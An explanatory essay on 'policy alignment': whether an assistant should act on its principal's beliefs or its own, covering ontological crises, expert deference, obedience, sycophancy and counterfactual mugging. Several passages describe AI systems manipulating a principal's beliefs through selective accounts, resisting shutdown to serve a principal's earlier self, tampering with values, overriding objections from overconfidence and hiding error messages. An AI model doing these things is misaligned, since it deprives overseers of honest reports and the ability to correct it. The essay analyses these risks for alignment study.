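Ghosts may look like an easier case, because if there are none, none of them is unhappy. Demski makes the example harder in stages. Suppose a principal and almost everyone they know explain their morality by the happiness of their ancestors' ghosts, including why people should be honest and diligent and should not murder relatives. Finding out that there are no ghosts would take away the stated reason for most of what the principal values. If P_H and U_H already cover worlds without ghosts, the assistant can still work out what the principal would want in one. In the last version, P_H and U_H don't cover such worlds, and the principal would not know what to do and would not trust their own first reaction.

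Suppose the principal had been planning to spend the family's savings on care for an elderly aunt, because the ancestors would wish it. Demski lists three ways in which the principal might revise their values:

- They could give up the explanations and keep the values. The aunt gets her care.
- They could give up every value they had explained by ghosts, which leaves pleasures such as beauty and dancing. The savings go elsewhere.
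- They could keep only what they would have come to value anyway. The aunt's care then depends on whether they would have looked after her without the ghost stories.

P_H may not determine which revision is right. If the principal gave the absence of ghosts a probability of zero, conditioning on it means dividing by zero. If the probability was tiny but not zero, conditioning works, but the assistant learns only what a world without ghosts would be like, not how good it would be. The assistant might also predict that the principal would make the second revision, but that is a forecast of how a shaken person will behave. The principal has said in advance that they wouldn't trust the result, and they need help thinking it through.

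Some readers doubted that people are ever in this position. One commenter on Demski's post pointed out that few of a person's values depend on ghosts. People protect their families because they care about them, and would keep doing so whether or not ghosts exist. Wei Dai had made a similar point in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012). The LessWrong wiki's entry on *ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai thought this was a mild case at most, because a world of gods, people and matter is not very different from one with no gods.

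These objections are convincing for ghosts, since most people in Demski's community would probably keep looking after their aunts. The objections are much less convincing for variables on which nearly all of a person's values depend. Dai observes that people's everyday models treat the self, other people and inert matter as basic kinds of thing, with pain attached to a person like a label. Physics contains no such labels. If an assistant's model had no variable for "person", the principal could not fall back on other values, because most of those concern persons too.

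### Keeping the human model

The assistant could plan with the principal's model, errors included. This guarantees that every input to U_H exists. Wentworth notes that expected utility has to be an expectation under the human's model, because the utility function is well defined only in that model. A coherent principal, judging by their own beliefs, would also choose this approach.

People already do this to some extent. According to Dai, they keep their everyday picture of the world and their values unchanged, and use physics only where it improves a prediction. A doctor can therefore use the chemistry of painkillers without first deciding which movements of particles constitute pain. Dai doubts that patching the everyday picture this way would be enough if people had a great many copies of themselves or merged into group minds, because the questions would then be about what counts as one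 person.

The drawback is bad predictions, as with the sleep treatment. More evidence might not help, because an assistant can't come to believe a hypothesis that its model can't express. But a principal who is still learning considers more than one picture of the world. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, has sketched a version in which the principal's values are stated in a fixed, loose vocabulary, and every hypothesis in the prior comes with a rule for describing its states in that vocabulary. The hypothesis that depression is a cluster would then include a rule for when a patient counts as depressed, and U_H would apply to that hypothesis. Somebody still has to supply the rule, and the principal in Demski's example cannot.

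Learning to satisfy values is hard when nobody can observe whether they are being satisfied. In *Reinforcement Learning with Imperceptible Rewards*, Kosoy studies agents whose rewards depend on things they cannot perceive, and finds that these agents can't learn the task without certain assumptions about the reward.

### Translating the values into a better model

Kosoy thought Wentworth's question was important but not especially new, because Peter de Blanc had asked nearly the same thing about a single agent in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is its account of what kinds of things exist. De Blanc's agent has a goal stated in one ontology, then adopts a more accurate one. For example, an agent that has learned classical physics might want to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In its new quantum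 model, atoms are no longer basic and may not appear at all. De Blanc called this situation an ontological crisis.

De Blanc's solution is to translate. For each state t of the new model, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state s of the old one. The utility of the new state is then the average

U_new(t) = Σ φ(s | t) · U_old(s)

De Blanc finds the map by choosing the pair of translations, one in each direction, that makes the two models as nearly interchangeable as possible. If the agent translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to a prediction made directly in the new model. Predictions of what the agent will see should also match between the two models.

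In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns there are five positions. A simple search found a map from the new positions to the old ones that matches the ends to the ends, the new second position to the old second and the new fourth to the old third, and splits the new middle position about evenly between the old second and third. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

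This goal is easy to carry over because the agent can tell when it has reached it. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the old third position, it would now value the fourth position at 1 and the middle one at about 0.5, and it is much less obvious that it should want this. De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

The best case for translation comes from a later paper, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), which shows when translation must succeed. It considers two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two separate chunks of a gas, but may use different latent variables to explain them. Each agent's variable accounts for everything the two chunks have in common, so the chunks are independent once its value is known. The first agent can guarantee that its variable is a function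 of the second agent's, whichever such variable the second agent uses, if and only if either chunk alone is enough to work out the value of the first agent's variable.

Temperature meets this condition, at least approximately. Anyone can estimate it from either chunk, and once they know it, they can learn nothing more about one chunk from the other. The second agent's variable must account for everything the two chunks share, so the temperature has to be recoverable from it. The condition is also necessary, because the second agent could use either chunk as their latent variable, and a variable that is a function of both choices must be recoverable from each chunk alone.

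Wentworth and Lorell also give practical reasons to expect shared concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the candidate meanings, and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. This is encouraging for concepts like trees and temperatures, but less so for depression. Suppose half the patients at a clinic are depressed according to the human model, and each of the five conditions affects 80% of depressed patients and 20% of the others. Finding one condition in a patient raises the probability of depression only from 0.5 to 0.8, so no single condition comes close to determining whether the patient is depressed, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

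The assistant could still translate as well as it can, by counting each patient as depressed to the degree that the human model would. If depression has a utility of −10, a patient with three of the five conditions counts as −8 and one with two counts as −2, so relieving one condition for the first patient is worth 6. A patient with all five counts as −9.99 and one with four as −9.85, so the same relief for the worst-off patient is worth only 0.14. The translation follows the human model exactly, but few people who wanted to eliminate depression would endorse treating the milder case first for that reason. (They might also care about the conditions themselves, which would soften the result.)

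Demski objects to translation because a concept in the principal's picture of the world may have no good counterpart in the assistant's, and the assistant should then recognise the failure rather than settle for the least bad match. Wentworth expects that a good method could report an error in such cases. Lang and Forré suggest replacing one set of features with another, but this requires a linear map between them that leaves the value of every outcome unchanged, which may not exist. Dai suspects that no translation may be principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness, since evolution put people's models of the world together piecemeal.

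Demski also objects that, even when a close match exists, the principal has no strong reason to want their values replaced by whatever fits best in a model they don't understand. De Blanc's criteria measure how well two models simulate each other, but a principal may care about something else.

### Letting the principal judge the models

Demski prefers to consider the problem from the point of view of the person being helped. That person may be unable to follow the AI's account of depression but can still judge the AI by its design and by what happens to patients. They can come to believe that the AI is better than they are at estimating how depressed people are.

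Demski compares this to trusting an expert. Imagine a psychiatrist who also has a doctorate in research psychology and has just won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed someone is over their own, even if they couldn't follow the theory. So the assistant should maximise the principal's values using models that, by the principal's own beliefs, track the things they care about well. (When such trust is justified is a question with formal conditions of its own.)

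The assistant's estimate has to track the true value of the variable, as the principal understands that variable. If the estimate only had to match the principal's own, the assistant could succeed by fooling the principal. This rule allows better predictions without requiring the assistant to believe in depression as a separate thing. It can also fail safely, because the assistant may not use any available model if the principal thinks that none of them tracks what they value.

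Nobody can check an estimate of a hidden variable against the variable itself. Demski accepts this and concludes that if hidden variables may not objectively exist, people have to say what would count as tracking them better. A principal who believes in ghosts might trust a medium more than any assistant, and an assistant following this rule would then have to consult the medium. If the principal stops believing in ghosts, no model tracks them, and the principal still has to choose among the three revisions. Demski hopes an assistant could learn people's standards for making such choices well, including when to abandon a concept like depression and restate their values without it.

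This answer is close to policy alignment, because a principal who trusts a model for some purpose will usually favour a policy of using it for that purpose. It can also lead to either of the other answers, because some principals would want the assistant to stay with familiar concepts, and others would approve a translation once someone had explained it.

### What a value learner cannot discard

Someone who finds all this a poor reason to act on P_H still has to learn much of it. To carry U_H into a better model, a value learner must know which variables the principal's model contains and how they are connected. It must also keep some of the probabilities. A hidden variable represents depression, rather than some other hidden cause, largely because of how strongly it is supposed to affect sleep, mood and so on. A value learner can discard the principal's view of how common depression is,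 or of whether a treatment will work, but without the links to things both parties can observe, the variable would have no meaning.

The observer of the walk to the closed noodle shop had to allow for a false belief, and an observer may also have to allow for a missing concept. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who stands in a bike lane without realising it is one, and might seem to want a bicycle to hit them. In the paper's experiments, simulated walkers crossed small grids in which some blocks had gaps, but some walkers treated the blocks as solid. One such walker preferred the pink goal but could reach it without using the gaps in only one of three grids, so it went to the yellow goal in the other two. A learner that assumed the walker knew about the gaps confidently inferred a preference for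 yellow, while one that also inferred how the walker saw the grid correctly identified the preference for pink.

One hundred human participants watched the same routes, and 70% judged this walker's preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in each of the three easier cases. Rane and colleagues told their learner in advance which feature a walker might overlook, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless such features.

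When the assistant's model lacks one of the principal's concepts, it can also be hard to tell what the two disagree about. Suppose they disagree about a programme of sleep treatment, which the principal counts as a success if it cures a patient's depression. The principal's 0.2 is the probability that the treatment removes a hidden cause. The assistant's 0.9 may be the probability that most of the five conditions will lift, since its model contains nothing closer to a cure. If the assistant then multiplies 0.9 by the principal's utility of 10 for a cure, it weights the value of a cure by the probability of a different event.

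## Trusting the assistant's beliefs too little or too much

An assistant and its principal may agree on what counts as success but disagree about how likely it is, with the assistant putting the chance at 0.9 and the principal at 0.2. The principal can treat the assistant's estimate as evidence. If plans that the assistant rates at 0.9 nearly always succeed, hearing "0.9" should change the principal's mind, even if the principal can't follow the reasoning behind it. How much it should change depends on how reliable the principal thinks the assistant is, and that opinion is part of P_H. So an assistant that acts on P_H may end up acting on P_A, because given the principal's own beliefs, it makes sense to rely on the assistant's.

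### When to let someone else decide

The traditional standard for deference is the reflection principle, which requires people to adopt an expert's probabilities as soon as they learn what these are. For a principal and an assistant, this means

P_H(A | P_A = ρ) = ρ(A)

for every proposition A and every probability function ρ that the assistant might have. A principal who meets this standard on every question has no reason to object to value learning. Once P_H takes the assistant's probabilities into account, it agrees with them, and the two rules choose the same action.

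*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why reflection is too strict for modest experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the ones to follow. Suppose a principal wants to rely on whichever of two models is better informed, and the first model is only 70% sure that it is better informed. If the principal supposes that the first model is better informed, reflection requires them to copy its probabilities, including the 70%. But the principal has to be 100% sure of what they are supposing.

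One popular repair, adopting the opinions that the expert would have after learning that it was the expert, is too lenient. An expert that always gives a probability of only 0.2 to whichever of two possibilities is true would pass the repaired test, because it could work out the truth if it learned what its own opinion was. But anyone who bet according to its actual forecasts would lose every time.

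Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. On their account, deferring to an expert means being willing to give it power of attorney. Whatever the decision, you expect to do at least as well if the expert chooses for you, using its probabilities and your utilities, as if you choose for yourself. They prove that this willingness is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. Let X be any quantity, such as the profit from a plan, and let E_H(X) and E_A(X) be the principal's and the assistant's estimates of it. The principal totally trusts the assistant if, for every X and every threshold t,

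E_H(X | E_A(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

If the principal learned that the assistant's estimate was at least t, the principal's estimate would also become at least t. The proof covers cases with finitely many possibilities.

A failure of total trust gives the principal a reason not to delegate. Suppose that on learning the assistant expects a profit of 5 or more, the principal would expect only 3. Suppose also that the choice is between the profit and a fixed payment just below 5. The assistant takes the payment unless it expects a profit of 5 or more. In that case it takes the profit, which the principal thinks is a mistake, so the principal expects to do better by always taking the payment.

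Someone can trust an expert on every yes-or-no question and still expect to lose by letting the expert decide. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, a person gives three outcomes probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, and can take a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13 respectively. By these probabilities the bet is worth −0.26. The person trusts an expert on every yes-or-no question, including conditional ones, but knows that the expert will value the bet at 0.3 or more and accept it.

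Total trust allows experts to be modest. Suppose a principal thinks two possibilities are equally likely, and the expert will give the first a probability of 0.9 if the first is true, and the second a probability of 0.8 if the second is true. The expert is uncertain in both cases but closer to the truth than the principal, so the principal should let it decide.

Most trust in experts is also limited to a subject. People trust a weather forecaster about rain, but not about share prices. The forum post *Local Trust*, based on work by Dorst and colleagues, describes a forecaster, Alice, who gives rain a probability of 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. The table shows how often a listener expects each forecast, and how likely the listener thinks rain is after hearing it.

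| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | Listener's probability of rain after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before hearing anything, the listener puts the probability of rain at 40%. The listener doesn't reflect Alice's opinions, because on learning that her probability is exactly 75%, they would raise theirs only to 70%. But they still totally trust her about rain. For example, if they learn only that her probability is at least 75%, theirs becomes exactly 75%.

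Suppose a ticket costs $72 and pays $100 if it rains. A listener who ignores Alice doesn't buy it and gains nothing. A listener who lets Alice decide expects to gain $1.20, and she buys whenever her forecast is 75% or more. A listener who hears her forecast and then decides does best, buying only when Alice is certain and expecting to gain about $1.87.

So the two rules can differ even when the principal totally trusts the assistant on some subject. A value-learning assistant with Alice's beliefs acts on the 75% and buys the ticket, while a policy-aligned one corrects the 75% to 70% and doesn't. The rules are guaranteed to agree only under reflection. Dorst and colleagues note that total trust amounts to reflection when it covers every question and the expert is not modest, which is a demanding standard for any assistant.

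### What "0.9" means to the principal

The disputed plan gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 20 if it fails, so it is worth carrying out if its chance of success exceeds 2/3. If the principal thinks that plans the assistant rates at 0.9 succeed 85% of the time, the plan is worth 8.5 − 3 = +5.5 to them, and they should let the assistant go ahead. If they think such plans succeed 60% of the time, it is worth 6 − 8 = −2, and they should refuse. A value-learning assistant goes ahead in both cases because it uses its own estimate of 0.9.

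The principal can delegate to the assistant even if the assistant's estimates aren't exact. If a plan can only be accepted or refused, then under P_H, the plans that the assistant rates above 2/3 must have an average chance of success of at least 2/3, and those it rates lower must average below 2/3. An overconfident assistant can still meet this condition.

It can also be far too timid. In an example from the comments on *Local Trust*, someone thinks rain has an even chance, but knows that the forecaster will say 0.6 if it is going to rain and 0.4 if it isn't. This person should bet using the forecaster's probabilities rather than their own. But if the forecaster decided on plans with these stakes, it would refuse every one, because 0.6 is below the required 2/3. A principal who went ahead whenever the forecaster said 0.6 would always succeed.

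The principal's trust in the assistant also has to be consistent with their prior. If they put the probability of success at 0.2 and would move to 0.85 on hearing "0.9", they can think there is at most a 0.2/0.85, or about 24%, chance that the assistant will say "0.9". Otherwise their overall probability of success would already be above 0.2. Someone who expects an assistant to give nearly every plan a high probability of success therefore shouldn't change their mind much when it does.

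### The costs of misplaced distrust and misplaced trust

A principal can lose by trusting the assistant's beliefs too little or too much. Suppose the assistant's "0.9" really means 0.85, but the principal thinks it means 0.6. They refuse each such plan and miss an average gain of 5.5. If "0.9" really means 0.6 and they think it means 0.85, they accept each plan and lose 2 on average. With these numbers, trusting too little is the worse mistake, and a principal who thinks both readings are equally likely should go ahead, since the average probability of 0.725 gives the plan an expected gain of 1.75.

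Ignoring warnings can do even more harm. Suppose leaving home before a possible flood has a utility of -1, and staying through a flood has a utility of -100. The principal puts the chance of a flood at 0.5% and stays. The assistant puts it at 20%, which makes the expected utility of staying -20. As with the winning lottery ticket, very little trust is enough to justify leaving. Suppose the principal would accept the 20% if the assistant's judgement were sound and keep to 0.5% otherwise. They should then leave if they think there is at least a 2.6% chance that it is sound. A policy-aligned assistant whose principal trusts it less than that can warn them, but it has to plan as if staying were better. Updating P_H on the assistant's evidence doesn't help if the principal treats that evidence as worthless.

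Too much trust in the assistant's beliefs exposes the principal to the assistant's errors and can make them harder to correct. Suppose a value-learning assistant is 90% sure that a plan will succeed, and then the principal objects. The assistant treats the objection as evidence. If it thinks that people object to 80% of bad plans and 40% of good ones, the objection halves the odds of success from 9:1 to 4.5:1. That still leaves a probability of about 82%, so the assistant goes ahead.

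The objection would stop the assistant only if the person were at least 4.5 times as likely to object to a bad plan as to a good one. If the assistant were 99% sure, the person would have to be about 50 times as likely. Few people are that discerning. The assistant may also be 99% sure because it has made a mistake, and its overconfidence would then make it less likely to heed the objection that could correct it.

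Deference can also spread errors from one person to another, as the forum post *Dangers of deference* describes. Someone who defers to a person's public statements may adopt beliefs that the person only pretends to hold. When people allocate resources according to opinions they took from others, they create openings for hype, fraud and power-grabbing. The problem grows when they choose whom to trust by how many others already do. An assistant with many users could have a similar effect. When a thousand people misjudge similar plans independently, their mistakes partly cancel out, which doesn't happen if they all get the same mistake from one assistant.

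### How obedient a robot should be

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives an early formal account of a similar trade-off. In its model, a human who knows what they want gives orders to a robot that doesn't. The robot can learn what the human wants from the orders, and it decides each time whether to obey. The human is more likely to order better actions but sometimes makes mistakes.

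The best-performing robot estimates the human's preferences from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best by that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that, on average, it never does worse than a robot that always obeys, and that it becomes blindly obedient only if the human never makes mistakes. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the human. People who make more mistakes have more to gain from such a robot in the end, but it takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are less informative.

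These results assume that the robot's model of the human is right. Suppose a travel assistant thinks its principal cares only about price and time. It can book the cheapest and fastest trip, the most expensive and slowest trip, or a trip exactly halfway between them in both price and time. The principal orders the middle trip because it stops near their mother's house. No combination of preferences about price and time makes that trip the best, so the assistant concludes that the order was a mistake and books another one.

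In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, Milli and colleagues gave a robot too few or too many features for describing the human's preferences. When features were missing, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When it had irrelevant extra features, it was more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed. So giving a robot too many features is much safer than giving it too few.

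How the robot estimates the human's preferences also matters. The optimal robot combines the orders with a prior over preferences. Another robot ignores the prior and adopts the preferences that make the orders most likely. Milli and colleagues prove that this second robot follows the human's first order whenever any robot that estimates preferences from orders would. Misjudging how often the human makes mistakes doesn't change the second robot's actions, though it may change the optimal robot's.

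To detect whether its model is missing something, the second robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether the model could explain each one on its own. If the model fails too often, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" until then.

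Their human and robot agree about how the world works. They disagree about what is best only because the human sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is still learning what the human wants. But the optimal robot, like the value learner, is guaranteed to do well only according to its own model, which may be wrong. The check for missing features would also be useful in disputes about facts. If an assistant's model of its principal often can't explain the principal's objections, the model may lack something the principal knows or cares about. The assistant should consider that before concluding that the principal is irrational.

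### Changing the principal's beliefs

Shah's worry about manipulation applies when an assistant aims for plans that the principal will rate highly when they decide, because it can then succeed by changing the principal's mind. After a full and fair account of the disputed plan, the principal still gives it a 0.2 chance of success and rejects it. After a selective account, they give it a 0.9 chance and rate it at +7. An assistant with this aim would prefer the selective account, whatever the plan's real chance of success.

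*The Pointers Problem* discusses the same incentive for values. In wireheading, an AI seizes control of its own reward signal. Demski describes the "hard problem" of wireheading as an AI meant to satisfy people's values changing those values to make them easier to satisfy. An AI meant to act on people's beliefs has a similar reason to make those beliefs more convenient. Value learners also have a reason to influence beliefs, since people who believe in a plan are less likely to switch off the assistant carrying it out.

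Current systems are already very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) examined whether conversational AI can out-persuade skilled people who have strong incentives to succeed. It concludes that frontier AI is more persuasive in conversation than the most expert and best-prepared people the researchers could recruit, and that training people does not appear to close the gap (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 462*). The abstract of Hackenburg's talk *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* (2026) describes a wider programme of experiments with over 100,000 participants.

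An assistant this persuasive makes the principal's agreement less informative. Suppose the principal expects that it could talk them into 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. They are then only about 1.2 times as likely to agree to a good plan as to a bad one. A principal who starts out giving a plan a 20% chance of success should therefore think, before the conversation, that if they end up agreeing to it, its chance is still only about 23%. By those beliefs, going ahead whenever they are persuaded has an expected value of about −13 each time.

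One possible remedy is to judge the assistant's actions by what the principal believed before the assistant could influence them. Demski considers two versions. In one, the assistant always serves the principal as they are at that moment, or were very slightly earlier. It can't gain by changing the principal's mind, because its current action is judged by the views they held before the change. But its goal changes as the principal does, so its actions today may conflict with its actions tomorrow. Demski points out that the assistant is only as inconsistent as the principal it serves.

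In the other version, the assistant serves the person as they were when they switched it on. This gives it a stable goal but makes it less corrigible. If the person later changes, the assistant might manipulate them or stop them from shutting it down in order to serve their earlier self. If it works correctly, it does so only when the earlier self would have approved.

Demski is writing about values, but locking in beliefs causes a similar problem. Suppose a principal switches the assistant on while thinking that its "0.9" means 0.85. A month later, they realize that they misread the evidence about its reliability and that "0.9" means only 0.6. They now want it to drop the plan. An assistant tied to their earlier beliefs still values the plan at +5.5 and goes ahead, unless the principal had already allowed for such a correction in those beliefs. A perfectly coherent principal would have done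 so from the start, but real people often notice mistakes they hadn't allowed for.

A third proposal, which Demski thinks comes from Stuart Armstrong, is to have the assistant plan as if it could not manipulate people. Someone would have to decide which kinds of influence count as manipulation. The assistant's predictions could also become very strange. In Demski's example, an AI must not manipulate its creator, Sally, who is in a room with Ben. The two are equally easy to influence and hear the same messages, but the AI has to plan as if Sally were immune. So it might prepare for them to react differently even though they will react the same way.

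### What a track record can show

A record of being right is a safer basis for trust than a persuasive argument. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems qualify as "Artificial Epistemic Authorities", partly because they have demonstrated their reliability. A record can settle some questions quickly. Suppose the principal wants to know whether plans the assistant rates at 0.9 succeed 85% or 60% of the time, and 17 of the last 20 such plans succeeded. That result is about 20 times as likely if the true rate is 85%, so a principal who began with even odds would now be about 95% sure of it.

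Scoring better than people on average is weaker evidence. Forecasters are often compared by the Brier score, the average squared difference between their probabilities and what happened, where lower is better. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which someone thinks an event has a 0.4 chance. Half the time, an expert says 0.9, and the event then happens 80% of the time. Otherwise, the expert says 0.4, and the event never happens. The expert's expected Brier score is 0.165, better than the person's 0.24.

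But suppose a plan gains 3 if the event happens and loses 17 if it doesn't, so it is worth accepting only above a probability of 0.85. The expert accepts it after saying 0.9, but the real probability is then 0.8, so the plan is worth 2.4 − 3.4 = −1. The person would have refused it and lost nothing. Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert's estimate of a quantity exactly when you expect it to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. They count a measure as reasonable if people always expect to score best by giving their honest estimate. So before relying on a forecaster for high-stakes decisions, a principal needs to know how often events happen after each kind of forecast, especially near the probability at which the decision would change.

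The principal's decisions can also distort the assistant's record. If the principal vetoes every plan they expect to fail, the record contains only plans that both parties liked. Even an excellent record of this kind may not show who is right when the two disagree. A principal who distrusts the assistant too much may never discover the mistake, because refused plans don't produce results. Letting the assistant try some small disputed plans would help, as would asking it to forecast events that neither of them controls.

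The largest gap concerns questions that take decades to resolve or never resolve. An assistant might be accurate about everything, or only about questions that resolve within a year. Both hypotheses predict the same record on one-year questions, so even a perfect record on them can't favour either. Trusting the assistant on longer-term questions therefore requires some other basis, such as evidence that it uses the same reasoning for both. There is some reason for doubt, because developers can test and train a model much more easily on questions whose answers they know.

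Sometimes a long forecast has consequences that the principal can check sooner. If the assistant thinks a plan will work for decades and the principal thinks it will collapse in ten years, they may also disagree about what will happen in the second year. If they don't, the principal can reasonably trust the assistant about next year and keep their own opinion about the eleventh, which is a form of local trust where the subject is defined by how soon the forecast can be checked.

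### Echoing the principal or acting on their beliefs

None of this works if the assistant reports whatever its principal already thinks. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. It affects what the assistant tells the principal, whereas policy alignment is a rule for choosing actions. The two are easy to confuse because both make the assistant's behaviour depend on what the principal believes.

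Suppose the principal gives the disputed plan a 0.2 chance of success. A sycophantic assistant claims to agree. A policy-aligned assistant gives its own estimate of 0.9 and explains why, since most principals would want to know. If the principal still expects the plan to fail, the assistant drops it. The outcome is then the same as with the sycophantic assistant, but the principal has had a chance to change their mind.

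Partial agreement can be just as damaging. If the assistant reports 0.55, halfway between the two estimates, a principal who takes the figure at face value refuses the plan. The figure is below the 2/3 threshold, whereas they would have accepted the plan at 0.9. A principal who knew exactly how far the assistant shaded its answers could correct for this, but few people would know that.

Sycophancy can also lead to too much trust. Suppose a principal gives another plan with the same stakes a 0.6 chance of success, which isn't quite enough to make it worth trying. The assistant agrees that the plan looks promising. The principal takes this for an independent opinion, and thinks the assistant would be three times as likely to say so about a good plan as about a bad one. Their odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of about 0.82, and they go ahead. If the assistant would have agreed in any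 case, they have learned nothing, and the plan is still worth −2 by their original beliefs.

Training on approval can encourage sycophancy, much as it can teach an AI to hide error messages, because a model can earn higher ratings by repeating its evaluators' mistakes. To check whether a model repeats users' opinions, developers can ask it the same factual question several times while varying the opinion the user states. The model's estimate should change only as far as that opinion is evidence about the answer. Developers need a different test to check whether the model acts on its principal's beliefs. In that test, the model has given its honest estimate, the principal has heard it and still disagrees, and the model could carry out the principal's plan anyway. A model could pass either test and fail the other, so a developer who wants policy alignment has to train separately for candour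 about the facts and restraint in acting on them.

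## Choosing policies from a prior fixed before the evidence

An assistant and its principal can also rank policies differently when someone predicts how the assistant would respond to evidence it never receives. A value-learning assistant may then refuse an offer its principal would want it to accept.

### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov introduced the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that is always honest and predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks a person for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the person $10,000, but only if it predicts that they would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the person will never meet Omega again.

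Someone who updates on the result of the coin toss keeps the $100, since paying can no longer bring them anything. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth $0. Anyone who knew about the offer in advance would gladly have signed a contract that fined them $1,000 for refusing. Nesov rules out such a contract by having the person hear of the offer only after the toss.

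Updateless choice means choosing the whole policy that looks best from a fixed prior. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed a decision theory of this kind, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the procedure. Before using any input, the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and picks the best one, f*. When it receives an input X, it returns f*(X). If the agent sees tails, it uses that observation to look up its action in f*, but not to recalculate which policy is best, so it pays.

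According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents that follow the two most common decision theories would agree to the deal if asked before the coin toss but refuse once the coin had landed. An AI with this kind of inconsistency has an incentive to rewrite itself, which is risky.

A symmetrical version of the game makes paying look more reasonable. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who pays and would also have paid if it had landed the other way. People who would pay whichever way it lands always end up $9,900 ahead, while people who would refuse both times get nothing.

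Whether paying is the better policy still depends on what else might happen. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If a person will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the expected value of paying is $4,950(1 − p) and that of refusing is $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent has to make this comparison even after it meets Omega, because it ranks policies by its prior.

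### A digit that only the assistant knows

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to a person who would pay when it is even. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit can treat it much like a coin, but a digit of pi couldn't have been different. Nesov suggests that Omega could alter the agent's program so that its check for odd digits returns the other answer, and then see what the altered program does.

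One commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if 1 were even, so the result would depend on how Omega made the alteration. The commenter did not raise this objection to a version in which Omega predicts what the agent would do if told that the digit was odd. Omega can find that out by running the agent's program with that message as input.

*Policy Alignment* uses the digit to separate P_A from P_H. Suppose an assistant starts with the first million digits of pi in memory as part of its prior, while its principal knows at most a hundred. Omega approaches the assistant with a digit that the assistant knows is even but the principal doesn't. A policy of paying is worth −$100 under P_A, which assigns no probability to the digit being odd, and +$4,950 under P_H. The value-learning assistant therefore refuses, even though it is already updateless. If Omega approaches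 the principal instead, the assistant may even try to stop them from accepting.

A policy-aligned assistant pays, but it still uses what it knows about pi. If someone offered an even bet on the digit, the principal would want the assistant to look it up and bet accordingly, and that policy ranks highest under P_H. The principal wants the assistant to act as if the digit were unknown only when the payoff depends on what the assistant would have done had the digit been different.

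Shah thought an AI that knew the digit should protect its principal from losing the money. A commenter also found it strange that someone who knows the digit would refuse to pay, while someone who only knows that their assistant knows it would want the assistant to pay. Demski answers that the policy's value depends on the prior. If a prior already settles the digit, there is no reward to hope for in exchange for the $100. Demski acknowledges that this won't persuade anyone who thinks people should refuse Omega in the first place.

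Even people who would pay when a bet depends on a coin may hesitate when it depends on a mathematical fact. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) points out that consistency seems to require an AI that can bet on digits of pi to keep a fixed prior over mathematical facts. It would then keep paying even when the digit was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Nobody has a good account of what such a prior should contain. Demski speculates that a policy-aligned assistant might not need such a prior, because it works from the principal's uncertainty about mathematics instead of its own.

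### A box with $1,000 or $10

For readers who would refuse Omega, Demski offers another example. Omega runs a short, quick algorithm that can still predict a more powerful AI because it uses a stronger logic. The assistant can take half or all of the money in a box. Omega puts in $1,000 if it predicts that the assistant will take half, and $10 otherwise. There is a short proof of what Omega will do, so the assistant's prior already includes that result as a theorem.

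The value-learning assistant knows how much is in the box, and all of any sum is better than half of it. It takes everything and gets $10. The principal hasn't seen the proof and thinks that Omega's prediction will probably match what the assistant does. If the principal thinks the prediction is right with probability q, taking half is worth 500q + 5(1 − q) and taking everything is worth 10q + 1,000(1 − q). Taking half is better if q is above about 0.67. A policy-aligned assistant whose principal trusts Omega that much gets $500. (Demski's comment has this assistant taking all the money, apparently by mistake, as another commenter noticed.)

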